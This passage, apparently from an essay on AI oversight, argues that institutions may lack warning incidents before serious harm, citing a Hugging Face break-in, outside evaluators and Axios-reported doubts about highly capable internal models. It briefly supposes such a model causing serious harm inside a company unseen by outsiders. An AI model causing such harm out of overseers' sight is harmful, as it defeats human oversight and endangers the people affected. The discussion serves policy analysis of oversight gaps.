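The two sides differ most over whether smaller incidents will come before serious ones. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage and led to outside evaluators being brought in within months. A slow institution can learn this way as long as early failures do little damage and the next one is not much worse. The doubts Axios reported weaken that assumption, because they concern models far more capable than those the public can use. If one of these models caused serious harm inside a company, outsiders might have had no smaller incident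 to learn from. Evaluators can provide some warning, but only about what they are allowed to see.
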